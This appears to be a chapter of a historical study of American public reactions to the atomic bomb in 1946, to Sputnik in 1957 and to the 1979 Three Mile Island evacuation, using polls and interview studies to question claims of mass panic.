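Early in 1946 a committee of the US Social Science Research Council proposed a study of what the public thought about the bomb. The Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation funded it, and Cornell University administered the money. Because the navy was about to test atomic bombs on old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, the researchers questioned people before the tests, in June 1946, and again after them, in August. They used ordinary polls and "intensive surveys", in which people explained their views in their own words. The full report, *Public reaction to the atomic bomb and world affairs* (Crutchfield, Campbell and colleagues, 1947), runs to 310 pages. Sylvia Eberhart, who co-wrote it, summarised the intensive interviews for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and her article (Eberhart, 1947) is the best evidence on how Americans lived with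 the news.

By August 1946, 98 percent of Americans had heard of the bomb, even though a third could not say, even vaguely, what the United Nations was for, and about one in 14 had no radio and read no newspaper or magazine. Almost everyone stressed how destructive the bomb was. Many were surprised that the explosions at Bikini did not sink more ships, but they still considered the bomb a weapon unlike any other.

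The interviewers asked people how worried they thought the country was about the bomb, and then, "How about yourself?" Half said they were not at all worried, many others said they were worried very little, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

When interviewers asked the non-worriers for their reasons, only one in seven said there was no real threat, for instance because America alone had the bomb, nobody would ever use it, or a defence would turn up. About 1 percent of those surveyed thought that people had exaggerated the danger. A smaller group felt safe because they were old and did not expect to see another war, or because they lived somewhere they thought no one would bother to attack.

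Most of the rest granted that the bomb was dangerous but talked about it as people talk about any distant trouble. One person knew that it could wipe out cities but said, "I let the government worry about it." Another compared it to living in a country with earthquakes, where it would do no good to go to bed worrying every night. Someone in the building trade said business was too complicated to leave time for thinking about the bomb. Another, who picked apples for a dollar a bushel, said, "Let it come. I don't think about it." A few took comfort from the bomb's power, since "you wouldn't even know it if one hit". Some Londoners had said almost the same about the V-2.

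### Avoidance rather than disbelief

Very few Americans doubted that the bomb was real, and few thought it was no threat. Those who saw no threat were one in seven of the non-worriers. That is about 7 percent of all adults if only the "not at all worried" count as non-worriers, and about 11 percent if everyone outside the worried quarter does. The apple picker and the person who left it to the government accepted that the danger was real but avoided thinking about it.

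A second comparison in Eberhart's article also suggests that disbelief in the danger did not keep people calm. Non-worriers were only a little more optimistic than worriers that America would find a defence or keep the bomb to itself, so people with nearly the same picture of the danger differed in whether they let it trouble them.

Many of them lacked *efficacy*, the belief that something useful can be done about a danger and that one is able to do it. A typical reason was "There is no use worrying about something you can't help." This is hard to call foolish, since a fruit picker had no influence over uranium and worrying would not have changed that. People can also avoid a subject without struggling to keep frightening thoughts away. Eberhart believed the main cause was a general lack of interest in anything outside daily life, and her figures on the United Nations support her. But these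 people were also voters, and a fifth of those who said they had voted in 1944 did not know what the United Nations was, at a time when governments were discussing whether to put the bomb under its control.

Boyer also finds that popular culture often played down the bomb. By 1947 the Manhattan telephone directory listed 45 companies with "atomic" in their names, including the Atomic Undergarment Company, and General Mills was offering children an "Atomic 'Bomb' Ring" for 15 cents and a cereal box top. He interprets this as an effort to avoid the deeper meaning of Hiroshima. He may be right, but a cereal promotion is weak evidence of what customers felt, and hardly anyone in the interviews made light of the bomb.

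### Holding on to a monopoly they expected to lose

In Gallup results released in October 1945, 71 percent of respondents wanted the United States to keep the secret of the bomb to itself, and 17 percent wanted to put it under the United Nations Security Council. Yet 65 percent expected other nations to develop the bomb anyway. If Gallup asked the same people both questions, at least 36 percent must have wanted to keep the secret while expecting other nations to develop the bomb, because the two shares add up to 136 percent.

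Those two answers do not strictly contradict each other, since a person might want to keep a lead for as long as it lasted. Eberhart's interviews revealed a clearer contradiction. Many people said the bomb had made peace easier to keep because other countries were too afraid of it to provoke America. But when asked directly, many of them also said that other countries would probably have the bomb before long. They could repeat the experts' forecast, but they still reasoned as if only America had the bomb. Some had a better argument, that no government would start a war if any side might use such a weapon. Eberhart suspected that they hoped this more than they believed it.

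Answers also depended on the wording of the question, so someone could have quoted one poll to claim that the public favoured international control and another to claim that it was strongly opposed. Most of those who opposed United Nations control in 1946 took it to mean handing the secret to foreigners. NORC had avoided the word "secret" in November 1945, when it asked whether the country should rely for its defence on making better bombs than anyone else or on a world organisation that would stop every country from using them. The world organisation was chosen by 48 percent and better bombs by 43 percent. In a further question about how such a ban could work, 54 percent chose a kind of world government with its own detectives to enforce it.

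Many Americans showed the same faith in their country's ability when asked about defence against the bomb. In Eberhart's study, well over a third thought the United States would develop a defence before other countries could build the bomb, a quarter thought no defence was possible, and a third had no opinion. Even relatively well-informed people often reasoned that because scientists had invented the bomb, they could also invent something to stop it.

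### The atomic scientists' campaign

Many scientists who had worked on the bomb were convinced there was no defence against it and that only international control could prevent an atomic war. From late 1945 they formed associations, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and gave speeches and broadcasts across the country. In 1946 they backed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority.

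The atomic scientists who spoke to the public set out to frighten people, and said so to one another. One veteran of the bomb project held that only "the preaching of doom" would reliably rouse the public. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker, "Scare them a little, and incidentally give them some scientific background." The speeches generally ended with an appeal to support international control of atomic energy. Boyer does not doubt that the scientists meant well. The danger was real, though arsenals that could destroy a civilisation were still years away.

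The scientists' campaign had critics from the start. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries could gain by cooperating. The writer Lewis Mumford thought in 1946 that the louder the scientists shouted, the less anyone heard them. David Lilienthal, who had helped write the control plan and then became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that the public had been fed horror stories for two years, and warned that "fear is an unreliable ally". His agency was promoting atomic energy, so he had his own reasons for preferring good news, and the press helped him spread it. In May 1947 *Collier's* illustrated an article on atomic medicine with a smiling former paraplegic walking out of a mushroom cloud, his wheelchair left behind.

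By 1947 many of the scientists were exhausted and had begun drifting away from the campaign. Congress had put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946, but the international plan had failed. Eugene Rabinowitch, a prominent campaigner, looked back on the effort in the *Bulletin* in January 1951, when the United States was developing the hydrogen bomb and some Americans wanted to use atomic weapons in Korea. He thought the scientists had left the public "half-educated", aware that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation was the way out. Boyer goes further and argues that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood of the early Cold War grew out of the terror the scientists had spread.

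The idea that the scientists' campaign terrified Americans into an arms race is hard to reconcile with Eberhart's interviews. In the summer of 1946, at the height of the campaign, only a quarter of Americans admitted to being worried, and half were "not at all worried". Her evidence suggests that the campaign only partly persuaded people. The public accepted that other countries would soon have the bomb, but many rejected the claim that there was no defence against it. She doubted that repeating either claim would do much good, because people could agree with both and still go about their business. The scientists gave plenty of reasons for fear, but very little that a person who did not follow the United Nations could see as a remedy. Psychologists later tested frightening messages by experiment, but in 1946 the scientists relied mostly on their own conviction.

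Opinion did change in one respect. Moore's *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* gives the later results of Gallup's question about the development of the bomb.

| | Good thing | Bad thing | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| 1947 | 55% | 38% | 7% |
| 1949 | 59% | 29% | 12% |

The share who thought the bomb a bad thing more than doubled in two years. The campaign may have contributed, as may worsening relations with the Soviet Union and John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, an account of six survivors that the *New Yorker* published at the end of August 1946. By the 1949 poll, the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, and that share had fallen back. This drop fits Rabinowitch's complaint better than anything in the 1946 interviews, since frightened people who see no hope in negotiation may well be glad that their side is armed.

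The failure of the plan itself has simpler explanations. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) attributes it to disagreement and poor organisation among the scientists, who never fully backed a national publicity campaign they had planned with the Ad Council, the advertising industry's public-service body. International control also needed the consent of the Soviet Union, which rejected the American terms, and even full public support in America could not have secured that consent.

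### Whether calm answers hid anxiety

Someone who says "I don't think about it" may be indifferent or may be suppressing a feeling. According to North Coast Journal's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Weart describes repression and numbing as well as fear, though chiefly from the 1950s to the 1980s. Boyer sees unease beneath the approval of 1945, and his best-documented case is Truman. The president never admitted a doubt in public, but in his diary that July he had wondered whether the bomb was the "fire destruction" of biblical prophecy. On 10 August, by one cabinet member's account, he said that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

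The interviews could have missed some fear. People may not want to confess it to a stranger, and Eberhart wrote that a quarter "admitted" to worry. The gap between that quarter and the 59 percent who had told NORC there was a very real danger of attack might look like unadmitted fear.

But the first question was about a feeling, while the second called for a forecast covering 25 years, which a person can make calmly. The interviewers had also made worry easier to admit by first asking about other people's. And if most people had been secretly preoccupied with the bomb, they should have paid attention to what governments were doing about it. Fewer than four in ten said they listened to any radio programmes on world affairs, and many did not understand what the argument over control was about. Fear can make people avoid a subject, but it does not explain why the same people also knew little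 about the United Nations, which was not a frightening subject.

Eberhart expected people to lose their calm quickly if the danger came close, and later polling partly supports her. In 1961, a year of fallout shelters and confrontation over Berlin, Gallup asked whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or plans, and 30 percent described a general dread or fear. The wording strongly encouraged that answer, so the figure is not comparable with the quarter who were worried in 1946. But it does show that many Americans would tell a pollster they feared the bomb when they had reason to feel it was near.

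## Sputnik, 1957: public opinion and the reaction in Washington

Soviet scientists announced their satellite two years before it flew, whereas the United States had built the atomic bomb in secret. On 4 October 1957 a Soviet rocket put Sputnik into orbit, a polished aluminium ball 58 centimetres across that weighed 84 kilograms and carried two beeping radio transmitters. By the time Radio Moscow reported the launch, Sputnik had crossed the United States twice without anyone there noticing, according to NASA's *Sputnik Night*.

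The satellite was harmless, but the rocket that launched it was a version of the R-7, the Soviet Union's new intercontinental missile. Many American politicians and editors concluded that a country able to launch Sputnik could also hit an American city with a nuclear warhead. Polls from the time suggest that most ordinary Americans were fairly calm, although histories often describe the weeks after the launch as a national panic.

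### An announcement that few people noticed

On 29 July 1955 the White House press secretary, James Hagerty, said that the United States would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year. NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* treats this announcement as the start of the space race. Four days later the Soviet scientist Leonid Sedov called a press conference in Copenhagen. He told about 50 journalists that a satellite would be possible within two years, according to Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik two years and two months after the press conference.

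There were more hints in 1957. Science News' *Russian Earth Satellite May Be in the Air Now* (1957) appeared on 18 May, less than five months before Sputnik's launch. In June a Soviet newspaper promised a launch "within next few months", according to RussianSpaceWeb. The same month the Soviet magazine *Radio* printed Sputnik's frequencies so that amateurs could listen for it. *Soviet Communications Journals as Sources of Intelligence*, a once-secret American article, quotes the notice in translation. In late August the Soviet news agency announced the first successful flight of an intercontinental missile. Siddiqi finds that Americans mostly ignored or dismissed the announcement, partly because outsiders knew so little about Soviet missiles. On 30 September, at a conference in Washington, a Soviet delegate said his country was "on the eve of the first artificial earth satellite". Launius,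 in *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, describes the speculation this caused among the scientists there.

American intelligence officers had been following the Soviet programme for years. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, Ryan and Keeley cite an official estimate from March 1957 that the Soviets could launch a satellite that year, but nobody knew the date. The CIA now says its scientific office reported in June that a launch was imminent, but Ryan and Keeley quote a memo of 5 July in which the agency's director, Allen Dulles, called the information on timing "very sketchy".

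About half of American adults had never heard of a satellite, so these announcements could not have meant much to them. Those who knew about satellites generally assumed that the United States would launch the first one, according to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of a book on Eisenhower's presidency. Even an attentive newspaper reader could therefore have expected a satellite and still been surprised that it was Russian.

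### Hearing of satellites and understanding them

Sputnik is a rare case in which a good survey was done before the event. About six months before the launch, the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed a probability sample of 1,919 adults in person about how they got their science news, and happened to ask about earth satellites (Withey and Davis 1984, *News Media Study, 1957*). In the spring of 1958, the Center repeated about a quarter of the questions with a new sample of about 1,550. The share who knew nothing of earth satellites fell from 54 percent before the launch to below 10 percent afterwards.

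The two samples differed slightly. For the University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior, Spring 1958*, interviewers spoke to one person in each family, preferably its head, who was usually the husband. Men knew more about satellites than women did, so a larger share of men in the 1958 sample could explain some of the apparent gain in knowledge, but not much of it. Even if interviewers had spoken only to men in 1958, and no man had learned anything since 1957, the share who knew nothing of satellites could have dropped below 10 percent only if about 98 percent of women had known nothing of them before the launch.

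Far fewer people learned what a satellite was. Donald Michael, a social psychologist and physicist who had advised the National Science Foundation on public attitudes, collected the available polls and presented them at a seminar in October 1958. The International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958) summarises his talk. In a survey of Baltimore by Sidney Hollander Associates, 60 percent had heard of earth satellites, but only about 17 percent had a realistic idea of what they were, and about as many understood what keeps one in orbit. Michael reported that these percentages hardly changed after Sputnik, despite a flood of popular articles. He probably meant only the two figures for understanding, since Baltimore would have been very unlike the rest of the country if the 60 percent had hardly changed either.

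The national surveys also showed that people rarely thought about satellites in scientific terms unless they had been to college or taken science courses. Newspapers were not much help because, according to Michael, they regularly confused science with engineering. The National Science Foundation's *The Year of the Earth Satellites* (1958) nevertheless claimed that the satellites had led Americans to recognise the importance of science "perhaps with more clarity than ever before", which the Foundation had an interest in believing. According to the Michigan surveys, most people held favourable but oversimplified views of science, and news of satellites was unlikely to change them much.

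### What people made of Sputnik

Michael also reported how people judged the event. He did not always say who the pollsters interviewed, and he gave no sample sizes for these results.

| Pollster | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Not described | About half were surprised |
| Gallup | People in Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige; 60% expected the United States to make the next great scientific advance |
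| Minneapolis Star and Tribune | People in Minnesota | 65% thought the United States could put up a satellite within 30 days of Sputnik |
| Opinion Research Corporation | Not described | 13% thought the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, 46% that it was at least level with Russia |

Half the public told Gallup they were surprised, but the share who had not expected a Soviet satellite was almost certainly larger. Many people in the sample had known nothing about the satellite before the launch, and some of them must have told the interviewer that they were not surprised. They may have meant that nothing the Russians did would surprise them, or that they did not much care.

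Minnesotans with a college education were somewhat less confident, at 56 percent. The first American satellite went up 119 days after Sputnik, but the Minnesota question was about what the country could do, and on that the optimists were not so wrong. Wernher von Braun, the army's rocket designer, told the incoming defense secretary on the night Sputnik was launched that he needed sixty days. A few days later a senior Pentagon official admitted to Eisenhower that an army rocket could have put up a satellite a year or more earlier. Hardly anyone in Minnesota can have known this, so their answers probably reflect confidence in their country more than knowledge of its rockets.

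In the Baltimore sample, 54 percent had no explanation for the Soviet success, 25 percent said the Russians tried harder, and 10 percent said they were simply better at that kind of thing. In Gallup's poll, 30 percent credited harder work, 20 percent German scientists and 15 percent better organisation, while only about a quarter had no explanation. Differences in wording may account for that smaller share.

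Michael concluded that public concern "was not great", which is fair if concern means fear. But many people recognised a setback. Half of the Washington and Chicago sample saw a blow to prestige, and 49 percent in the Opinion Research poll thought the country was behind. Only 13 percent called it dangerous, and Michael reported no questions about whether people felt afraid or had done anything differently. Many of these people could see bad news and carry on as usual, like Americans who had accepted the danger of the bomb without worrying about it.

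Some observers found little public alarm over Sputnik. In Sheboygan, Wisconsin, an Associated Press reporter usually got a grin and a joke when he asked about it. The astronomer Allen Hynek thought people felt the country had lost the ball on its own 40-yard line but would still win the game. The opinion analyst Samuel Lubell partly disagreed. In New Jersey, he sensed misgivings behind the unconcern and a feeling that the country had to do something to catch up. NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air* reports that when the news broke, some people went outside to look for the satellite, while others stayed in to watch a new television comedy. Two months later, by one estimate, only 4 percent of Americans had seen either of the two Sputniks then in orbit.

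Michael's seminar audience heard that the jokes in Sheboygan meant a refusal to admit that America was behind at all. If so, the jokes were a form of denial that played down what the event meant. The Opinion Research result is harder to classify, because the 46 percent who thought the country at least level with Russia were wrong about satellites but had a defensible view of military strength. The Soviet Union needed such a powerful rocket partly because its engineers could not yet make light instruments. Soviet warheads were still too large for the missile's nose cone, and the missile's guidance was poor. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told the president in December 1957 that the United States was probably behind in missiles because it had started later, but that its progress was "impressive".

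### Policy-makers, issue makers and the public

Michael divided Americans into policy-makers in Washington, the public at large, and *issue makers*, the journalists, politicians and experts who say in public what an event means. A senator could be both a policy-maker and an issue maker. On the morning after the launch, the New York Times gave Sputnik an unusual three-row headline, while the Milwaukee Sentinel ran a short article on page three. Michael thought the Milwaukee paper's coverage was closer to how most Americans reacted.

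He argued that policy-makers judged public excitement by the amount of news coverage and by what the issue makers said. Both groups overestimated public feeling, and many of their members used the occasion to pursue old grievances. Officials and generals then added to the confusion with contradictory statements. He concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public".

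The other speaker at the seminar, Raymond Bauer of Harvard, had studied the same problem in trade policy. Polls in 1953–55 showed a majority in favour of the Reciprocal Trade Act, which allowed the president to negotiate lower tariffs, but 90 percent of the mail to Congress favoured protection, so a congressman who relied on his mail would have badly misjudged public opinion. Bauer was also cautious about the polls, because the majority disappeared when the question mentioned harm to American firms.

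Michael had no survey of officials, so his claim about Washington depends on what they said and did. Within a day, Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat from Missouri, called the satellite proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles and said that the country's future might be at stake. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic Senate majority leader, later recalled that on the night of the launch "the sky seemed almost alien". According to The Globalist, von Braun told army officials in a secret briefing on 29 October that Sputnik was a "national tragedy". Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, repeats an exchange in which the budget director predicted that people would forget the satellite within six months, and the former diplomat Perle Mesta replied that "in six months we may all be dead".

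Not everyone in Washington was alarmed. Eisenhower had known about the Soviet programme for years, and photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. At a press conference on 9 October he said that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He did not mention the spy flights, and in November he rejected Dulles's advice to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Without that evidence he sounded complacent to his critics. The historian Robert Divine, quoted in *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, praises Eisenhower's restraint but says he failed to convince the American people "that all was well in the world". If Michael was right about the polls, a good part of the public had never been very worried, and it was mostly editors and senators whom Eisenhower failed to convince.

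### The case for "near-hysteria"

An official assessment from the time seems to contradict Michael. The United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) is dated 17 October, less than two weeks after the launch. According to NASA's summary, the agency concluded that American prestige had suffered severely, that allies feared a shift in military power and that Soviet propaganda had become more believable. It also concluded that "near-hysteria" in the United States was adding to friendly countries' worries.

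The agency's informal assessment covered opinion around the world. Foreigners and American diplomats would have learned about the mood in the United States mainly from its newspapers and politicians, as Michael said Washington did. The assessment is therefore good evidence of how American alarm looked from abroad, but weak evidence of what people in Minnesota or Baltimore felt. It may well be right that the alarm spread to other countries. A later State Department *National Intelligence Estimate* supports the assessment on prestige, its main subject. It found that Soviet scientific success and well-publicised American failures had led other countries to look more closely at American power and guarantees.

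Eisenhower also used the word, writing later that one of his two problems that autumn had been to "relieve the current wave of near-hysteria". He told his science advisers that people were alarmed and that the alarm might be put to good use. So he believed that the public shared the reaction, even though he thought it excessive. This fits Michael's account of how Washington misread the country, although Eisenhower may have been thinking mainly of newspapers and Congress.

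Several historians have also described a general panic. Launius wrote that "hysteria" was the only word that began to capture the mood on 5 October, and that Sputnik had a "Pearl Harbor" effect on public opinion. Ryan and Keeley state that "Americans panicked" but cite no survey. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* says the launch led to a panic, but a page later it quotes the historian Yanek Mieczkowski, who rejects this. "The vast majority of Americans did not panic after Sputnik," he writes, and attributes the crisis to "elite voices", mainly politicians and journalists. Some of them sincerely feared for the country, and others saw that Eisenhower was vulnerable. Defence firms and scientists could also expect more government money.

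Launius himself gave a different account in a later interview, telling Wall in *Sputnik Moments* that people had not been "running around with their hair on fire" and had mostly found the new age exciting. As evidence, he said that reporters at Eisenhower's press conference asked a couple of questions about Sputnik and then moved on to Little Rock, Arkansas, where the president had sent troops to enforce school desegregation. But *Sputnik and the Race for Space* describes 245 reporters pressing Eisenhower repeatedly about the satellite, and places most of the questions about Little Rock a week earlier. Launius's second account agrees better with the polls, but the press conference is poor evidence for it, and in any case shows what reporters cared about rather than what the public did.

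Wilkinson read magazines, newspapers and the letters they printed. Within 48 hours American papers were presenting Sputnik as proof of Soviet superiority in missiles. The Atlanta Constitution quoted an official of the American satellite programme, who said that if the Russians could launch a satellite "they can drop ICBMs on us". Wilkinson concludes that the media in many ways created the crisis, but also that the fear was widespread among the public. His material supports the first conclusion better than the second, because newspapers chose which letters to print. Even so, some of the letters defended Eisenhower or objected to the talk of a crisis.

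None of this was panic in the strict sense, since Americans had nowhere to flee and do not seem to have tried. "Moral panic" does not describe the public well either. In the one poll that asked about danger, only 13 percent thought the country was dangerously behind. The term better fits some editors and senators, who broadly agreed that there was a threat and exaggerated it. But they were right that the Soviet Union had built an intercontinental missile, and in October 1957 they had no access to the intelligence that reassured Eisenhower.

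### Sputnik 2 and the failed Vanguard launch

Much of Michael's evidence concerns the first satellite. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second, Sputnik 2, which weighed 508 kilograms, six times as much as the first, and carried a dog called Laika. The rocket had to be powerful enough to send a warhead some 5,000 miles. Four days after the launch, Eisenhower spoke to the nation from the Oval Office. He said that the Soviets were probably ahead in satellites but that the free world was stronger overall, and he announced that Killian would become his science adviser.

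The White House then invited the press to watch the first American attempt. On 6 December the Vanguard rocket, carrying a 1.6-kilogram satellite, rose about a metre, shook and exploded on live television. Launius told Wall that concern fully developed only then, after what he called three strikes, because it looked as if "the Soviets could do nothing wrong, and the Americans could do nothing right".

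The sequence is plausible. Anyone could understand an exploding rocket on television without knowing what keeps a satellite in orbit. The explosion also damaged the belief that America would soon catch up, which had probably kept many people calm in October. Some people had told the Minnesota pollsters that the country could launch a satellite within 30 days, but two months later its attempt had failed. Michael cited no repeated polls that could confirm that concern grew, however, and ten months after the Vanguard failure he still concluded that, overall, the public had not been traumatised.

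Growing concern in Washington is much easier to document. Symington asked for an investigation on the first weekend. On 25 November Johnson opened Senate hearings into the country's defence and space programmes, at which Eisenhower and the Republicans were blamed for spending too little and organising badly. In January 1958, before the United States had launched anything, Johnson told Democratic senators that whoever won the race into space would have "total control over the earth". Launius accepts that Johnson was really worried, but says he also saw a chance to attack the Republicans as they had attacked the Democrats over China and Korea.

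Von Braun's army team finally launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. Launius says the launch eased some of the political pressure, but not enough to stop the government reorganisation already under way.

### The laws and agencies of 1958

Sputnik was a *focusing event*, a sudden event that draws public and official attention to a problem and may lead to new policy. Wall dates three major changes to the year after the launch. In February 1958 the government created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a Pentagon body for advanced military research now called DARPA. In September Congress passed the National Defense Education Act to train more and better scientists and engineers. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) began work on 1 October.

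Launius describes how NASA came about. Members of Congress and others proposed several plans that winter, including one for a whole department of science and technology, but Eisenhower resisted them. On 4 February he gave way and asked Killian to have the president's scientific advisers design a space organisation. They proposed building it on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a small civilian research body founded in 1915. This suited Eisenhower, who wanted a limited programme that would not raise tensions with the Soviet Union. Congress passed the necessary law that summer, and he signed it on 29 July.

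At each step the people pressing for change were senators, scientists, officers and officials. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* describes how Eisenhower agreed to more defence spending than he thought necessary, and to a federal role in education that made him uncomfortable, to hold off critics who wanted far more. The polls Michael collected did not include questions about whether people wanted a space agency or more money for schools, so they cannot show that the public opposed these measures or was indifferent to them. Lubell's voters in New Jersey wanted the country to do something. But only about one person in six had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, so the public is unlikely to have demanded a particular kind of agency to launch them.

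Many of the plans were older than Sputnik, so elite alarm is not the whole explanation either. In *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, Shanahan (2014) disputes the usual view that Eisenhower's space policy was just a response to the satellite. NASA's historians take a middle position in *Sputnik Night*. They say the agency was a product of fears after Sputnik, but its form owed much to cautious policies from earlier in the decade. In Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007), the historian Erik Conway says rocket engineers in both countries had struggled for years to interest their political leaders in space. Sputnik gave the American engineers an audience in Congress for proposals they already had.

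Symington and others warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. This fear did more than any other to raise military spending, but it turned out to be exaggerated. Wilkinson reports that by 1963 American officials were asking where the gap had gone, and had concluded that it had once been a serious possibility but never developed as people had feared.

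## Three Mile Island, 1979: evacuation and opinion after a reactor accident

About 144,000 people in Pennsylvania left their homes after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in the spring of 1979, although the governor had advised only a few thousand to go. There is good evidence on both behaviour and opinion, because researchers interviewed residents within months and pollsters had already been asking the rest of the country about nuclear power for years.

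At about four in the morning on Wednesday 28 March, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, ten miles from Harrisburg, the state capital. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel wrongly indicated that the valve had closed. The operators also believed that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, though nobody knew this until engineers could examine it years later. Little radioactive material escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, later estimated that the two million people in the area received an average extra dose of about one millirem, a fraction of the dose from a chest X-ray.

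A 1975 study for the NRC had estimated the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 for each year a reactor ran. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-disaster at a nuclear plant, opened twelve days before the accident.

### Official statements from 28 to 30 March

Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant, said on Wednesday morning that it had recorded no significant radiation outside the plant and expected none. Shortly before eleven, Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, passed on the company's assurance that everything was under control. At the same press conference, a state nuclear engineer said that radioactive iodine had been detected off the site. That afternoon Scranton asked Jack Herbein, a vice-president of the company, why he had not told reporters about a release of radiation. "It didn't come up," Herbein replied. At half past four Scranton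 told the press that the situation was "more complex than the company first led us to believe".

On Thursday Governor Richard Thornburgh said there was "no cause for alarm", and an NRC inspector who appeared with him told reporters that the danger was over for people off the site. That night the NRC told the governor's office that the core was more badly damaged than it had thought and that further releases were likely.

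The situation worsened on Friday, when operators vented some radioactive gas and a helicopter measured 1,200 millirems an hour directly above the stack. By coincidence, NRC staff near Washington had just calculated the same figure for people on the ground. They assumed the reading confirmed their calculation and recommended an evacuation. The state's own radiation experts disagreed, but a county emergency director had already told radio listeners that an order to leave might be coming. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, then told Governor Thornburgh that nobody needed to leave, and Thornburgh asked people within ten miles to stay indoors with their windows shut. At about eleven, Herbein gave reporters a much lower radiation figure and said he did not see why the company had to tell them everything it did. Around half past twelve, Thornburgh advised pregnant women and pre-school children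 within five miles of the plant to leave, and closed the schools there.

In a little over three hours, a family with a baby four miles from the plant could have heard that everyone might have to evacuate, that everyone should stay indoors, and that the baby should be taken away. Conflicting messages continued over the weekend. An NRC official told reporters that a meltdown was possible, and on Saturday evening a news agency reported that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. NRC staff in Washington also feared an explosion. Their colleagues at the plant doubted it and were right, because the bubble contained too little oxygen to burn.

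President Carter appointed a commission on the accident under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published at the end of October 1979, blamed bad information about the accident mainly on the sources and much less on the press. Neither the company nor the NRC had a plan for informing the public during an accident. The commission also had researchers analyse the news coverage, and they found more reassuring statements than alarming ones.

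### Who left

In July and August 1979 Mountain West Research, a firm working for the NRC, telephoned about 1,500 households. Its randomised quota sample had 450 households within five miles of the plant, 350 between five and ten miles, 200 between ten and fifteen, and the rest in small groups 25 to 55 miles away. *Research Information Letter # 82* (Budnitz, 1980), which summarises the results, reports that about 144,000 people left, or 39 percent of those living within 15 miles.

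The share of people who evacuated fell with distance, from about 60 percent within five miles to 44 percent in the next ring and 32 percent in the outer one. More than half of the people within 15 miles lived in that outer ring, but the survey firm interviewed only 200 households there, which makes the estimated total less precise. A reasonable margin of error is at least 4 percentage points, or some 15,000 people. Other surveys produced somewhat higher estimates. Faulty memory is less of a concern than in many surveys, because people are unlikely to forget within four months whether they left home for several days.

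The governor's advice covered about 3,400 people, according to a document from the Nuclear Information and Resource Service (NIRS), which campaigns against nuclear power. About 42 people left for every person he had advised to go. Even if each of the 3,400, who included young children, had left with three relatives, they would have made up less than a tenth of the total. When people leave without being told to by the authorities, planners call it *shadow evacuation*. NIRS also gives a total of up to 200,000 evacuees and equates it with 39 percent of the population within 15 miles, but 39 percent of that population is 144,000. The larger number may include people from farther away.

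Those who left travelled 100 miles and stayed away for five days on average. The median distance in a study cited by NIRS was 85 miles, which is consistent with the higher average because a few very long journeys can raise an average above the median. People went much farther than evacuees usually do in floods and hurricanes. Most stayed with friends or relatives, and few families needed the public evacuation centre in Hershey. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history of the accident, includes a photograph of a family arriving there. Households that evacuated spent an average of $198, a little less than an ordinary worker earned in a week.

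### The reasons people gave

In the full report on the telephone survey, the sociologist Cynthia Flynn describes why people evacuated. About nine in ten said the situation had seemed dangerous, and roughly eight in ten said the information they were getting was confusing. Three-quarters wanted to avoid the confusion or danger of a forced evacuation later, and around six in ten were protecting children. People could give more than one reason, and many evidently did.

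The survey therefore only partly supports the common view that conflicting official statements drove people out. Those who stayed had heard the same statements. If confusion alone had made people leave, those 14 miles away should have left about as often as those three miles away, but they were only about half as likely to. It seems more likely that the contradictions left residents unable to tell how large the danger was, so they relied on what they did know, such as how close they lived and whether they had small children.

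The governor's advice probably also led more people to leave. He meant it as a precaution for those most sensitive to radiation, but a parent could easily wonder why the air was unsafe for a four-year-old five miles from the plant but safe for a six-year-old half a mile farther away. Residents couldn't see or smell the radiation, so they had no way to check.

Many of those who stayed said they were waiting for an order to evacuate. Many also said that whatever happened was in God's hands, much as some Londoners had felt about the V-2.

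### Why the evacuation was not panic

The people who left were often very frightened, but their flight would count as panic only if it also ignored other people and left them worse off. The evacuees took their children, went to relatives and came home within the week, none of which looks like disregard for others.

The best evidence against this view is that some hospitals near the plant ran short of staff that weekend because doctors and nurses had left. A patient might reasonably have felt abandoned. Like the Hiroshima survivors who hurried past the injured to find their own families, the staff who left had competing duties, and some had children at home. But their absence made things harder for others, and of everything in the evacuation it comes closest to the definition. The telephone survey was not designed to find out whether anyone had left a dependent relative behind.

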